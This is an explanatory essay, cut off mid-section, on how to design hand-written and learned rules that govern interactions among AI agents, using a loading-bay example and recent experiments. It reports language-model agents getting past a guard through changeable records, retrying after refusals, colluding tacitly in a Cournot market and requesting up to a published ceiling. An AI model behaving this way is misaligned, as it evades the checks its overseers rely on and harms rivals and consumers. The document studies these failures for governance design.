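# Learned and hand-written rules for interactions among AI agents

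## What rules of interaction are and how to judge them

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions with little step-by-step human direction. When several of them trade, hand each other work or share a resource, some rule has to determine which of them may do what. People can write that rule themselves or use an optimisation process to find one. The choice affects how easily anyone can foresee, inspect, dispute and answer for what happens under the rule.

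Suppose rival delivery firms share a loading bay behind a shopping street, and each firm has an agent that books the bay for its vans. The landlord starts with written rules that vans unload in order of arrival and none may hold the bay for more than 45 minutes. One morning the bay comes free with three vans waiting. The first is a furniture van that needs 40 minutes, and the two behind it are parcel vans that need five minutes each. Under these rules, the three vans wait 0, 40 and 45 minutes from that moment, or 85 minutes in total. The parcel drivers resent this, but they and anyone else there can work out the waits beforehand.

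The landlord then replaces the queue with a trained allocation policy. In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Here the observations are the waiting vans, their cargo and the traffic, and the output is the van that goes next. The landlord chooses only the objective, which is the score that training should maximise. A training program produces the mapping by adjusting a neural network over thousands of simulated mornings until the score stops improving. If the objective rewards the lowest total waiting time, a well-trained policy would send in the parcel vans first. The waits would then be 0, 5 and 10 minutes, for a total of 15 minutes compared with 85 under the queue.

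That is a large gain, but it leaves the furniture firm worse off, because its van can wait all morning if parcel vans keep arriving. Nobody in the landlord's office decided that furniture should come last, and the firm can't cite a clause that puts it there. The result follows from the objective and from how long sofas take to unload.

### The terms

A rule of interaction specifies what agents may, must or must not do to or with one another, or how they divide shared resources. The term excludes instructions that concern one agent alone, such as recharging at 20 per cent, and statutes addressed to the companies that build agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as multi-agent whenever its agents can affect what each other does or knows, even if only through a shared file system.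 Two booking agents that never exchange messages still interact if each keeps finding the same bay filled by the other's vans.

The rule-setter is the person or body that puts a rule in force, whether it wrote the rule or trained it. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work under the rule. In a warehouse where one company runs every robot, that company is both. At the loading bay, the landlord sets the rule and the firms deploy the agents, so the landlord can change the rule but not the agents. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance, in which several organisations accept a common framework while each governs its own agents. They distinguish it from singular governance, where one organisation has authority over everything, and from open environments, where no central authority exists and a common rule can come about only through voluntary standards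 or habit.

A hand-written rule is one that people chose and stated in words, formulas or code. Research on social laws and electronic institutions has dealt with such rules for decades. The content of a learned rule comes from optimisation or repeated interaction. The landlord's neural network is a learned rule. If the firms' agents fall into a habit of leaving the bay to whoever gave way last time, that habit is also a learned rule.

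Rules are often partly learned and partly hand-written. If the landlord writes the rules for the queue but lets an optimiser pick the time limit, only the limit is learned. Even a fully trained rule usually depends on a human choice, because people usually write the objective it is trained on, though they don't decide each case directly.

Rules can also be judged by whether they are readable. A rule is readable if a competent person can work out from its text what it requires in a given case. Whether a rule was learned or written by hand does not determine whether it is readable, as the example of the bay shows.

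| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | "Vans unload in order of arrival and leave within 45 minutes." | 40,000 lines of dispatch code, with ten years of exceptions by programmers who have since left |
| **Learned** | Seven plain sentences that a search program arrived at by scoring thousands of candidate texts in simulation | A neural network with millions of numerical weights |

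The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the best-known examples differ on both. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares the expert systems of the 1980s with today's language models. Engineers filled the older systems with IF–THEN rules gathered from human experts and could trace any answer step by step, which makes such a system a "glass box". A language model holds its knowledge implicitly in the weights of a network and is a "black box".

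The other two cells also have real examples. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that executes its terms automatically, is hand-written, but many people bound by one could not say what it will do. Evolved constitutions, which are rule texts that a search process has improved by trial, are learned but written in ordinary sentences. Distillation, which replaces a complex learned policy with a simpler rule that behaves much like it, also produces learned rules that people can read. An engineer who watched the landlord's network for a month might find that "shortest unloading time first" reproduces nearly all its choices. That sentence would still be a learned rule, and people could read it, but it would give a different result from the network in the remaining cases.

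A readable rule does not make the behaviour of the agents under it equally clear. A language-model agent can receive a clear sentence and act on a different interpretation. Reid and colleagues list this "specification-execution gap" among the risk factors even where a single organisation controls every agent.

### Four tests

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what the rule will require and what effects it will have. Under the queue, anyone who can see the line and knows the unloading times can work out when a fish van that arrives at 8:50 behind three others will unload. The queue's wider effects are harder to foresee. Because only arrival order counts, the firms' agents may start sending vans at five in the morning to hold a place, which would fill up the street.

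How a system fails also matters. Bădică and colleagues note that when a question falls outside an expert system's rules, the system fails openly or returns "I don't know", while a language model gives a plausible answer that may be false. People can plan for open failures, even though they are a nuisance.

Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what the rule is and whether the agents followed it. To test it, an outsider could ask the landlord for the rule that was in force last Tuesday and every allocation made under it. Good records matter as much as plain wording. A landlord who kept the exact network and its inputs can rerun Tuesday morning and check each allocation, provided the policy has no random element, even though nobody can explain why the network ranks the vans as it does. If the rule is a one-line queue rule but the landlord kept no log of arrivals, nobody can check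 whether it was followed.

Contestability is whether those affected can challenge the rule, or a decision under it, and have it changed. For the furniture firm, this depends on whom it can complain to and what that person can change. An address for complaints is of little use if the clerk who reads them cannot overrule the system. The firm may want today's van let in, or it may want a maximum wait for everybody. Setting a maximum wait means adding a sentence to the written queue rule, but the trained policy would need a new objective or constraint, another round of training and a check that nothing else has shifted. A barrier that opens every fifteen minutes whatever happens is predictable, but drivers have no way to challenge it, so predictability is no substitute for contestability.

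Accountability is whether some identifiable party must explain an outcome and bear the consequences. If the fish spoiled, the inspector's last question would be who has to explain it and who pays. Reid and colleagues want a responsible party for each agent, answerable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. They also concede that some outcomes have no single point of failure because they emerge from the interaction. Every booking agent at the bay may have worked as its owner intended while the fish spoiled in the street. Nobody would then be responsible for the loss, even if every agent had a named owner, which is a good reason to name someone answerable for the rule as well.

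### Algorithmic regulation

Legal scholars already have a framework for rules that software applies, called algorithmic regulation, which Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, set out in 2017. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) restates it as the sustained and intentional use of algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. The definition in a 2019 book that Yeung edited with Martin Lodge, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021), adds that algorithmic regulation uses knowledge that computers continually generate from data collected in real time.

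Yeung takes from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, the idea that such a system needs a standard, a way to monitor what the regulated parties do, and a way to correct them. Each of these three components has two versions, which gives eight forms of algorithmic regulation. The standard can be fixed, like the 45-minute limit, or adaptive, like a limit that changes through the day to keep the line moving. Monitoring can rely on records of what vans have done or on predictions of which vans will overstay. Correction can be automatic, as when the system charges the firm at once, or advisory, as when it recommends a charge and an attendant decides.

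Whether a standard adapts is separate from whether it is learned. The landlord could write a formula by hand that sets the limit at 45 minutes, minus five for each van waiting. That limit would adapt all day, and anyone could check it with simple arithmetic. If an optimiser instead chose 35 minutes after a month of simulations, and the landlord painted that number on the wall, the limit would be learned but also fixed and readable.

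*Extending the Framework of Algorithmic Regulation*, by Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht, reworks the three components as representation, direction and intervention, using Uber's management of its drivers as a case study. "Representation" usefully corrects "monitoring", which sounds like neutral watching. At the bay, somebody has to decide whether a van counts as having arrived when it turns into the street or when it stops at the barrier, and under a queue rule that decision can determine who goes first.

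The framework fits software agents fairly well, and in one respect better than it fits people. A rule-setter can often correct an agent before it acts by using a guard, a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action and blocks forbidden ones. However, the framework does not cover every learned rule. Ulbricht and Yeung reserve the term for systems that someone designed and deployed for a regulatory purpose, but recognise that algorithms also take part in social order that emerges without design. The habit of giving way in turn would be emergent order, at least until the landlord adopted it.

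### What the agent protocols of 2026 settle

Agents from rival firms need common technical standards before they can deal with one another, and by late 2026 they have several. A booking agent can read the bay's timetable through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside tools and data. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the current version, dated 28 July 2026, as a break with the earlier standard.

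An agent can use Agent2Agent (A2A) to ask another firm's agent to swap slots. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Each agent publishes a card listing its skills and address. Another agent can then send it a task and track whether the task is submitted, completed or failed. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed in December 2025, though Forkast reports that each keeps its own technical steering committee.

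Payment has split into layers, which Hwang (2026) describes in a Korean newspaper column, *에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다*. Two standards handle orders and checkout: ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, and UCP, from Google and Shopify. Google's AP2 supplies signed proof that a user authorised the agent to pay. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, which announced in April that its members would develop it further (FIDO Alliance, 2026). According to the FIDO Alliance, the latest version covers purchases with no human present, on instructions the user approved beforehand.

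Below these, x402 and a rival called MPP handle the payments. Coinbase started x402, and a foundation with 40 members has maintained it since July (Linux Foundation, 2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, a server answers a request with status code 402 and its terms, the agent sends back a signed authorisation, and the server reports settlement. Hwang cites about 75 million such payments in the 30 days before the foundation's launch, worth some $24 million, or an average of 32 cents each.

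The Personal Agent Protocol, the newest protocol, comes closest to a rule of interaction. Dina (2026) reported in October, in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, that Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are behind it. Under the protocol, a hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking. The Personal Agent Protocol provides a place for such rules but leaves each company to set its own.

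It is less clear how much agents use all this to deal with each other. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in supply chains and finance. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of industry representatives in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connect agents with one another deliberately. Both can be true, since a company can support a standard long before much of its business relies on it.

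These protocols let the fish van's agent read the timetable, message its rivals, prove its authority and pay, but they do not determine who unloads at 8:50. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) notes that the A2A specification does not define negotiation, conflict resolution or consensus-seeking as such, and that MCP is not a governance system.

Kang and Diponegoro (2026) made the most systematic check in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*. They scored five protocols, including A2A and the version of MCP that preceded July's, on six requirements for collective decisions: admission of members, structured deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and a tamper-evident log from which an auditor can replay the decision. Each requirement was worth two points if fully supported and one if partially supported, for a maximum of 12. No protocol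 scored above 2, and MCP and A2A scored 1 each. None of the five supported voting, recording dissent or escalation to a human, even partially.

The scoring is strict because it credits only what a specification itself defines. A2A allows extensions that could add the missing parts, although Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one. One can also doubt whether a message standard should define voting. More important for the loading bay, they deliberately left resource allocation off the list because they treat it as an outcome of governance. A protocol could therefore get full marks without specifying who gets the bay.

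Other gaps concern accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists liability among the matters A2A leaves open, along with how consent and authority pass from one agent to another when it delegates. Payment standards have a similar gap. Hwang points out that whichever protocol wins, someone must still decide how much an agent may spend, with whom and on what conditions, and what stops it when it goes wrong. Setting those limits is up to the wallet's owner.

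## Writing the rule by hand

If the landlord decides against a trained policy, somebody must write a better rule than the queue. They must choose what the rule covers, how precisely to word it, where to enforce it and what an agent may do after a refusal. These choices depend on one another. For example, a barrier with a clock can enforce a 45-minute limit, but it cannot enforce "be considerate to other drivers" unless somebody first interprets the phrase.

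### What to regulate

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) is the classic treatment of this choice, and its example is mobile robots that share a building. One programmer could plan every robot's movements, but nobody controls all the robots in a place like Stanford, where one project expected about a hundred, each programmed by a different member of the department. Alternatively, everyone could program freely and let the robots settle each near-collision as it arose, by negotiating or appealing to a central controller. The controller might then get more appeals than it could handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

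A social law is a compromise between these extremes. The designers forbid some actions in advance, such as driving on the left of a path, and every programmer can then count on the other robots not to take them. The robots avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages, and each robot still plans its own route.

Even for traffic, a good law is harder to write than it looks. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied robots that move one square at a time on an n-by-n grid and must never share a square. For robots that cannot sense each other, they wrote a law that sends every robot around one fixed loop through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need nearly 10,000 steps to reach an adjacent square.

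Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can do better. Shoham and Tennenholtz's law for these robots lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original one. Robots pass each junction in order of arrival, with ties going to those travelling along a column. If they followed the more obvious rule of giving way to the robot on the right, four robots that reached a crossing together would wait for each other forever. Inside each block, robots follow a prescribed path with a prescribed wait. As long as the robots are few for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, whatever the other robots are doing. A crossing of the grid that would take n steps therefore takes about three times as long.

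The law prescribes a wait to spare the robots repeated stops and restarts, which use extra time and energy. If the first step after a stop takes only 1.5 times as much time and energy as a normal step, the designers can drop the wait, and a trip then takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would on an empty grid. The best wording therefore depends on the robots' motors, so a drafter needs to know about them as well as the floor plan.

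For the general problem, Shoham and Tennenholtz write a social law as a list of pairs, each with an action and a condition under which agents must not take it. They then mark the states that an agent may need to reach, such as "at the bay" and "back on the road" in the loading bay example. A law is useful if an agent in any marked state has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to reach any other marked state, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail this test because it is too loose to stop other agents from blocking the way, or because it is so strict that it forbids moves the agent itself may need.

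Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known search method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. NP-completeness does not imply that the search must take exponential time. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT, the logic problem Shoham and Tennenholtz used in their proof, requires exponential time, until the result that the blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered in October as "The Exponential Time Refutation".

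The search becomes tractable if agents have few moves in each state, have few places they must be able to reach, and can get there with short plans that don't involve chance. It is also tractable if an agent consists of separate components, each subject to only a handful of laws. Designers need to run the search only once, so they may tolerate a slow one. A law that a program found this way would be a learned rule, though a readable one. Designers can instead write a law by hand for one setting, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did for the grid and as engineers did for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners. A setting may have several useful laws, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) compared such laws by how little they restrict agents and how simple they are.

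All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, some laws might be irrational to follow. A parcel firm gains by cutting ahead of a furniture van in the queue for the bay, so the queue needs enforcement. A rule to keep right doesn't, because the firm gains nothing by driving on the left when everyone else keeps right.

A rule-setter can also regulate what agents tell each other, without restricting their moves. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which six identical agents fished the same stock for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. Under one protocol, agents shared their decisions and reasoning with their neighbours, and each had to infer where the group was heading. Chopra calls this style A2A, after Google's protocol. Under the other,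 the Ripple Effect Protocol, each agent also sent a short statement of how its behaviour would change if conditions changed. Software beside each agent combined the neighbours' statements into a signal that shaped that agent's next decision.

Both groups fished the stock down from about 2,500 to under 200 in the first few rounds. With the A2A style, the stock stayed near collapse at 29 fish because one agent would hold back while another sharply increased its catch. With the Ripple Effect Protocol, the agents cut back at roughly the same time and the stock recovered to 701. They also caught more fish over the whole run, 4,480 against 3,454, and earned $44,100 against $25,324.

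This evidence is thin, because Chopra, whose project developed the winning protocol, gives neither the number of runs nor the language model behind the agents. The experiment also didn't test a plain catch limit, which a fisheries ministry would probably try first. A limit might have prevented the early crash that happened under both protocols. Still, the experiment shows an easily overlooked kind of rule, in which people specify the format of the messages and how to combine them, but not how many fish an agent can take.

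### How specific to be

The landlord could forbid vans to hold the bay for more than 45 minutes, or forbid them to hold it unreasonably long. Lawyers call the first a rule, in a narrow sense of the word, and the second a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas an adjudicator decides afterward what a standard required. Rules therefore usually take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use, because everyone who wants to comply must figure out what they require, and whoever judges the conduct must do so again.

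In an invented example, a company that runs loading bays across a country can spend $200,000 on a precise rule, including surveys of unloading times, and then $0.01 each time an agent or a guard applies it. A standard would cost $20,000 to draft but $0.10 per use, because a language model has to weigh the circumstances. After N uses, the rule has cost 200,000 + 0.01N dollars and the standard 20,000 + 0.10N. The two costs are equal at 2 million uses. The standard is cheaper at 500,000 uses, costing $70,000 against the rule's $205,000, but at 10 million uses it costs $1,020,000 and the rule $300,000.

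A single bay with 60 bookings a day would take 91 years to reach 2 million uses, so its landlord should write a standard or borrow someone else's rule. Payment agents, by contrast, would pass 2 million uses in less than a day at the rate Hwang reported for x402. If cheaper language models cut the cost of weighing the circumstances from $0.10 to $0.02, the break-even point would rise from 2 million to 18 million uses.

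These sums leave out the cost of bad results. A 45-minute limit forces out a furniture van that needs 50 minutes on an empty morning, but lets a parcel driver drink coffee for 40 minutes while others wait. If the precise rule produced one such mistake in every thousand uses, at $50 each, its cost per use would rise from $0.01 to $0.06. If the standard made no mistakes, the break-even point would then be 4.5 million. The drafter could reduce the mistakes with a table of limits by cargo and hour, which would cost more to write. Kaplow treats the choice of how complex to make a rule as a separate decision. The single limit and the table are both rules, because the landlord fixes their content in advance, but the table is more complex.

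Precise wording has an advantage that the cost per use does not include. Kaplow argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule when they can easily find out beforehand how it applies to them. A booking agent can check a planned stay against a 45-minute limit before it sends the van, but it cannot check whether the stay is "unreasonably long" until it knows how the landlord has judged earlier cases. However, if a precise rule is wrong, software will repeat the error in every case, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged welfare recipients' incomes to calculate debts.

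Agents that know a numerical limit can also start requesting exactly that amount when they need less. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, part of the POLIS research programme on rules for AI agents. Four language-model agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing capacity, and software cut every request to at most 30. When agents with a selfish objective needed less than 30, the number of requests for exactly 30 rose from zero out of 256 when they did not know the limit to seven when they did. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from two to 16 out of 256.

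Those effects are small, and both counts fell to zero when Abdullah X added a short instruction telling the agents to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what their task needed. A landlord who publishes a 45-minute limit could add a similar instruction, in case agents start booking 45 minutes for a five-minute delivery.

### Where to enforce

The landlord can put the rule in the agents' instructions, have a guard check every booking, or let the vans in and fine offenders afterwards. Because the firms write those instructions, the landlord can publish the rule but cannot ensure that the agents receive it.

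Researchers built electronic institutions, programs that check agents' dealings in advance, long before there were language-model agents. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) takes as its model an auction house, where a raised hand is a bid and any other gesture has no effect. The designer of an electronic auction house first lists the roles, such as buyer and seller, and reserves staff roles like auctioneer for the institution's own agents. The designer then divides the business into scenes, such as registering goods, bidding and paying. Each scene is a diagram of states and the messages that lead from one state to the next. Finally, the designer writes norms, which are obligations that follow certain messages, such as the duty to pay after a winning bid.

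In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) describe the program that enforces such a design. Agents communicate only through AMELI, which accepts a message only if it fits the current state of the scene and meets any constraint there, for example that a bid must exceed the last one. It also keeps a list of each agent's outstanding obligations. Esteva and colleagues expected self-interested and even fraudulent agents, so AMELI, unlike social laws, does not rely on agents to obey. Because it works by filtering messages, it can block a forbidden bid but cannot make the winner send the money.

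In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent itself carry out the check. Before each consequential action, a language-model agent would consult the written rules and then go ahead, correct its plan or refer the matter to a person. They draw on psychological research which finds that people comply more reliably with rules they have internalised than with rules that others impose. The analogy is weakened by the fact, which they concede, that a language model does not internalise rules as people do but reads them afresh each time, and can give different verdicts on the same question.

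The main POLIS experiment compares written instructions with guards. In each episode, a planning agent at a company called Alpha holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to work on it. The agent can use a specialist inside Alpha or a more attractive one at another company, Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval or, in some scenarios, after authorised removal of sensitive content. Abdullah X lowered the payoff for staying inside Alpha in steps from 10 to 2. The payoff for sending the file to Beta stayed at 10, or 9 with approval. Each of the six regimes had 384 episodes, one for each combination of 96 scenarios and four language models.

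| Regime | What the agent knew | What checked its actions | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No restriction on delegation | Nothing | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short instruction | A brief rule about company boundaries | Nothing | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed instruction | The rule, and that routine processing of a file does not lift the restriction | Nothing | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
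| Detailed instruction with permission record | The detailed rule and the file's original permission | Nothing | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard using changeable records | That a guard checked the file's current permission | The guard | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard using reliable records | That a guard checked the file's original permission | The guard | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

Without a rule, the share of episodes with a violation rose from zero to 20.8 per cent as staying inside Alpha became less rewarding. The detailed instruction and the guard with reliable records both brought violations to zero. The agents never attempted a forbidden transfer under the detailed instruction, but they attempted forbidden transfers in 51 episodes under the guard, which stopped every attempt. Removing the guard in the belief that the agents had learned to behave would therefore be a serious mistake.

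The other guard failed because it relied on a record that could change during the work. Abdullah X had designed some scenarios so that this record could diverge from the file's original permission, and all 22 violations happened in those scenarios. Each time, the guard applied its test correctly but used incorrect information. How often agents took advantage of this depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations, Mistral Small 4 committed four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. At the loading bay, a barrier that opens for "perishable goods" would have the same weakness if the firms could edit the cargo description after booking.

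The detailed instruction told agents that the restriction still applied after routine processing, while agents under the weaker guard learned only which record the guard would check. The two conditions therefore differed in both information and enforcement, so the comparison does not show that good instructions work better than code. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent. When Abdullah X described the same tasks in three different wordings, the violation rate under the detailed instruction was 1.7 per cent, while the guard with reliable records still had no violations.

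The experiment also provides little evidence about how agents act together, because a single language model made all the routing decisions and an episode ended once that model had handed the file to a capable specialist. The experiment used none of the leading models of late 2026.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two active agents in the same market and found that a written instruction had almost no effect. Each agent ran a firm and decided every round how much to make of two products. Prices fell as total output rose, a setup economists call a Cournot market. The usual benchmark for such a market is the point at which neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. The firms can earn more than they would at that point if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers graded this market division from tier 0 (no sign) to tier 4 (severe),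 based on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product became.

Ninety markets ran under each of three regimes. The first had no rule, the second added a written ban on collusion to the firms' prompts, and the third had a public list of offences and penalties. A program enforced the list by watching the market's published figures. A firm could receive a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. The average tier was 3.10 with no rule, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of markets with no rule, 44 per cent with the written ban and 6 per cent with penalties.

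The probability of a penalty times its cost must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market brings a firm $300 more per round and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least $600. The published threat was seldom enough by itself. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 markets, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

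The penalties may not account for the whole effect. Each round, firms under that regime also received a status notice advising them to diversify across products, which was more practical guidance than the written ban contained. The program also checked for the same concentration and specialisation that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later used to grade the markets.

The two experiments used very different instructions and settings, which may explain why they seem to disagree about written instructions. In POLIS, the detailed instruction named the forbidden act, dealt with likely excuses and stated what to do instead. The other experiment's ban on collusion told firms not to restrict output below "competitive levels", but their prompts gave no figure for those levels. Both the ban and the rest of the prompt also told each firm to set quantities that maximised its own profit. A firm could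 therefore leave one product to its rival because the other was more profitable, and treat this as compliance.

Agents in POLIS also had much less to lose by obeying. An approved transfer to Beta earned 9 points and a forbidden one earned 10, so a well-informed agent gave up at most one point. In the Cournot market, a firm that stopped colluding lost the extra profit and received nothing in return. A forbidden transfer is also a single act by one agent, while market division is a pattern that two firms develop over many rounds without exchanging messages.

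Neither experiment varied these features separately, so the explanation is a conjecture. It fits the POLIS result, where the short instruction left more than half of the violations in place. A drafter could reasonably rely on an instruction when an agent can recognise the forbidden act and has a lawful alternative that is only slightly worse for it, and plan for a guard or penalties when the agent has much to gain from breaking the rule.

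### What happens after a refusal

A guard that ended every task at the first forbidden attempt would have a perfect safety record, but it would also stop tasks that could still be finished lawfully. In POLIS, the planning agent kept control after a refusal and could try another action, up to a limit of six actions per episode. The agent finished the task lawfully in 44 of the 51 episodes in which the guard with reliable records refused an action.

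The same freedom is risky when the guard has a weakness. The guard with changeable records refused at least one action in 32 episodes. In 22 of them the agent then completed the task lawfully, but in eight it later committed a violation. A refusal reveals something about what the guard checks, and an agent still pursuing the forbidden result can use its remaining attempts to look for another way to reach it. A rule-setter can reduce that risk by limiting the number of attempts or passing the case to a person after the second refusal.

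The drafter should also state what an agent may do after a refusal. When the barrier turns away a parcel van at 8:50, the rule should specify whether the booking agent may ask again at once, take the 9:30 slot or request an exception, and from whom. Otherwise the agent may repeat the request every second. The detailed instruction in POLIS told agents to use the specialist inside the company if there was one, and otherwise to seek approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content.

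A penalised firm also needs a way to regain its standing, because otherwise it has little reason to reform. In the Cournot experiment, warnings and suspensions expired after a set time. A fined firm could earn credits by returning to competitive behaviour for two rounds, and each credit lowered its fine level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also made suspension hard to reach. The enforcement program rejected 244 requests for suspension because the firm's suspicious behaviour had not yet lasted long enough.

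### How written rules fail

Some rules fail because they leave cases uncovered. Under the one-way traffic law for robots, a robot with no task might have to keep driving, because it may stop only behind a stationary robot or where the law prescribes a wait. Shoham and Tennenholtz noticed this and suggested setting aside places to rest. Electronic institutions have a gap by design. Arcos and colleagues state that an institution does not, in principle, govern what agents agree outside it. At the bay, two firms could obey every booking rule and still sell each other places in the queue by private message.

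Rules can conflict when drafters at different levels write them for the same act. Bandara and colleagues propose four layers of rules, for the whole organisation, the workflow, the individual agent and the particular situation, and require every action to satisfy all four. Suppose the landlord's company requires all its sites to unload chilled goods within 20 minutes of arrival, while the bay's own rule is strict order of arrival. If a fish van pulls up behind a furniture van that needs 40 minutes, any decision breaks one of the rules. The drafter can prevent this by stating which rule prevails. The tools that Arcos and colleagues describe can help find such conflicts early, because they verify the design of an electronic institution and simulate it before any outside agent joins.

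When a rule uses vague words, the agents have to decide what the drafter left undefined. Examples are "unreasonably long", "competitive levels" and "helpful, harmless, honest", a common baseline instruction for language models. A standard in Kaplow's sense is deliberately vague and relies on an adjudicator to settle its meaning later. If nobody adjudicates, or the rulings never reach the agents, each agent keeps using its own interpretation.

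Agents also respond differently to the same text. Under the written ban on collusion, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 in markets where both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 where both used GPT-5 Mini. Each of those averages comes from only 15 markets, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a landlord who tested a rule on one model could not assume it would work on the models the delivery firms use, or on next year's version of the same model.

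A well-meant instruction can cause trouble in the same way. In the computing-capacity experiment, Abdullah X found that GPT-4.1 Mini agents with no limit on requests shared the capacity with an efficiency of 0.997 out of 1 when each pursued its own payoff, but only 0.825 when they were told to maximise total welfare. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a further study. The agents' written reasoning suggests a cause. Some took concern for the whole group as a reason to request enough for the group's needs as well as their own, and several did so at once.

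## Learning the rule

A drafter can find and fix problems in a rule by trying it on test agents, reading the results and changing the wording. If a program revises the wording and keeps the version that scores best, the rule is learned. People then do less of the drafting, but they still choose the rule's purpose and whose interests it serves.

### The procedure

The rule-setter must first choose an objective for the optimiser to pursue. At the loading bay, the landlord could choose to minimise the total waiting time, which puts the furniture van last, or the longest wait, which lets the van in once it has waited longer than the others.

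Next, the rule-setter needs simulated participants, because training can take hundreds of thousands of adjustments, too many to test with real drivers. The participants can be programs that pursue their own payoff, neural networks that imitate recorded behaviour, or language models given a written role. If the landlord records only the firms that use the bay most, the networks will imitate those firms and the rule will suit their habits.

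The optimiser then runs a candidate rule on the simulated participants, scores the outcome, changes the rule and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train policies, the optimiser adjusts a network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The rule-setter decides what information the rule may use. For example, a landlord who wants to treat all firms alike can withhold their names from the network, although their cargo may still identify them.

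If a rule does well in simulation, the rule-setter should then test it with participants who had no part in its training and compare it with a good hand-written rule. At this stage the rule-setter also decides what to measure besides the objective, such as how unequal the waiting times are, since inequality can't count against the rule if nobody measures it.

Finally, somebody decides whether to put in force the network itself, a table of precomputed choices like the one in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, or a formula or text distilled from the network. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that transparency helps give social policies legitimacy, and that large networks trained by reinforcement learning are often hard to interpret.

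### Auctions, taxes and votes

Auctions are useful for testing an optimiser because economists have proved which designs are best in some simple cases. RegretNet, a pair of networks that determine who wins an auction and what each bidder pays, finds those designs. Tacchetti and colleagues report that in cases where nobody knows the best design, it also earns sellers more than earlier designs.

Tax policy has no known right answer to check a learned rule against. In *The AI Economist* (2022), simulated players gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a planner trained to maximise productivity multiplied by equality set their income tax. The planner's marginal rates were above 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt any electorate would accept these rates, and they use the case to ask whether simulated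 players who maximise their own payoff behave enough like people.

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) changed both the objective and the players. Four people received unequal numbers of coins and could pay some into a fund that grew and was then shared out. The researchers trained networks to imitate how people played and voted, and then trained a planner to win the imitators' votes. The planner learned to pay players according to the share of their starting coins they contributed, and to pay little to those who contributed less than about half.

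With new players, this policy won more votes than the researchers' own rules and people who acted as the planner. However, winning votes is also a contestable objective. One player in each group could be richer than the other three, and the researchers counted votes by simple majority, which Tacchetti and colleagues warn can override legitimate minority views.

### Sharing a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, followed the procedure from the objective to a readable rule. Their game has four players, a manager and a pool of 200 units. Each round, the manager divides the pool among the players. Each player keeps some units as pay and returns the rest, which grow by 40 per cent and refill the pool up to its maximum of 200. If the pool runs out, it can't recover.

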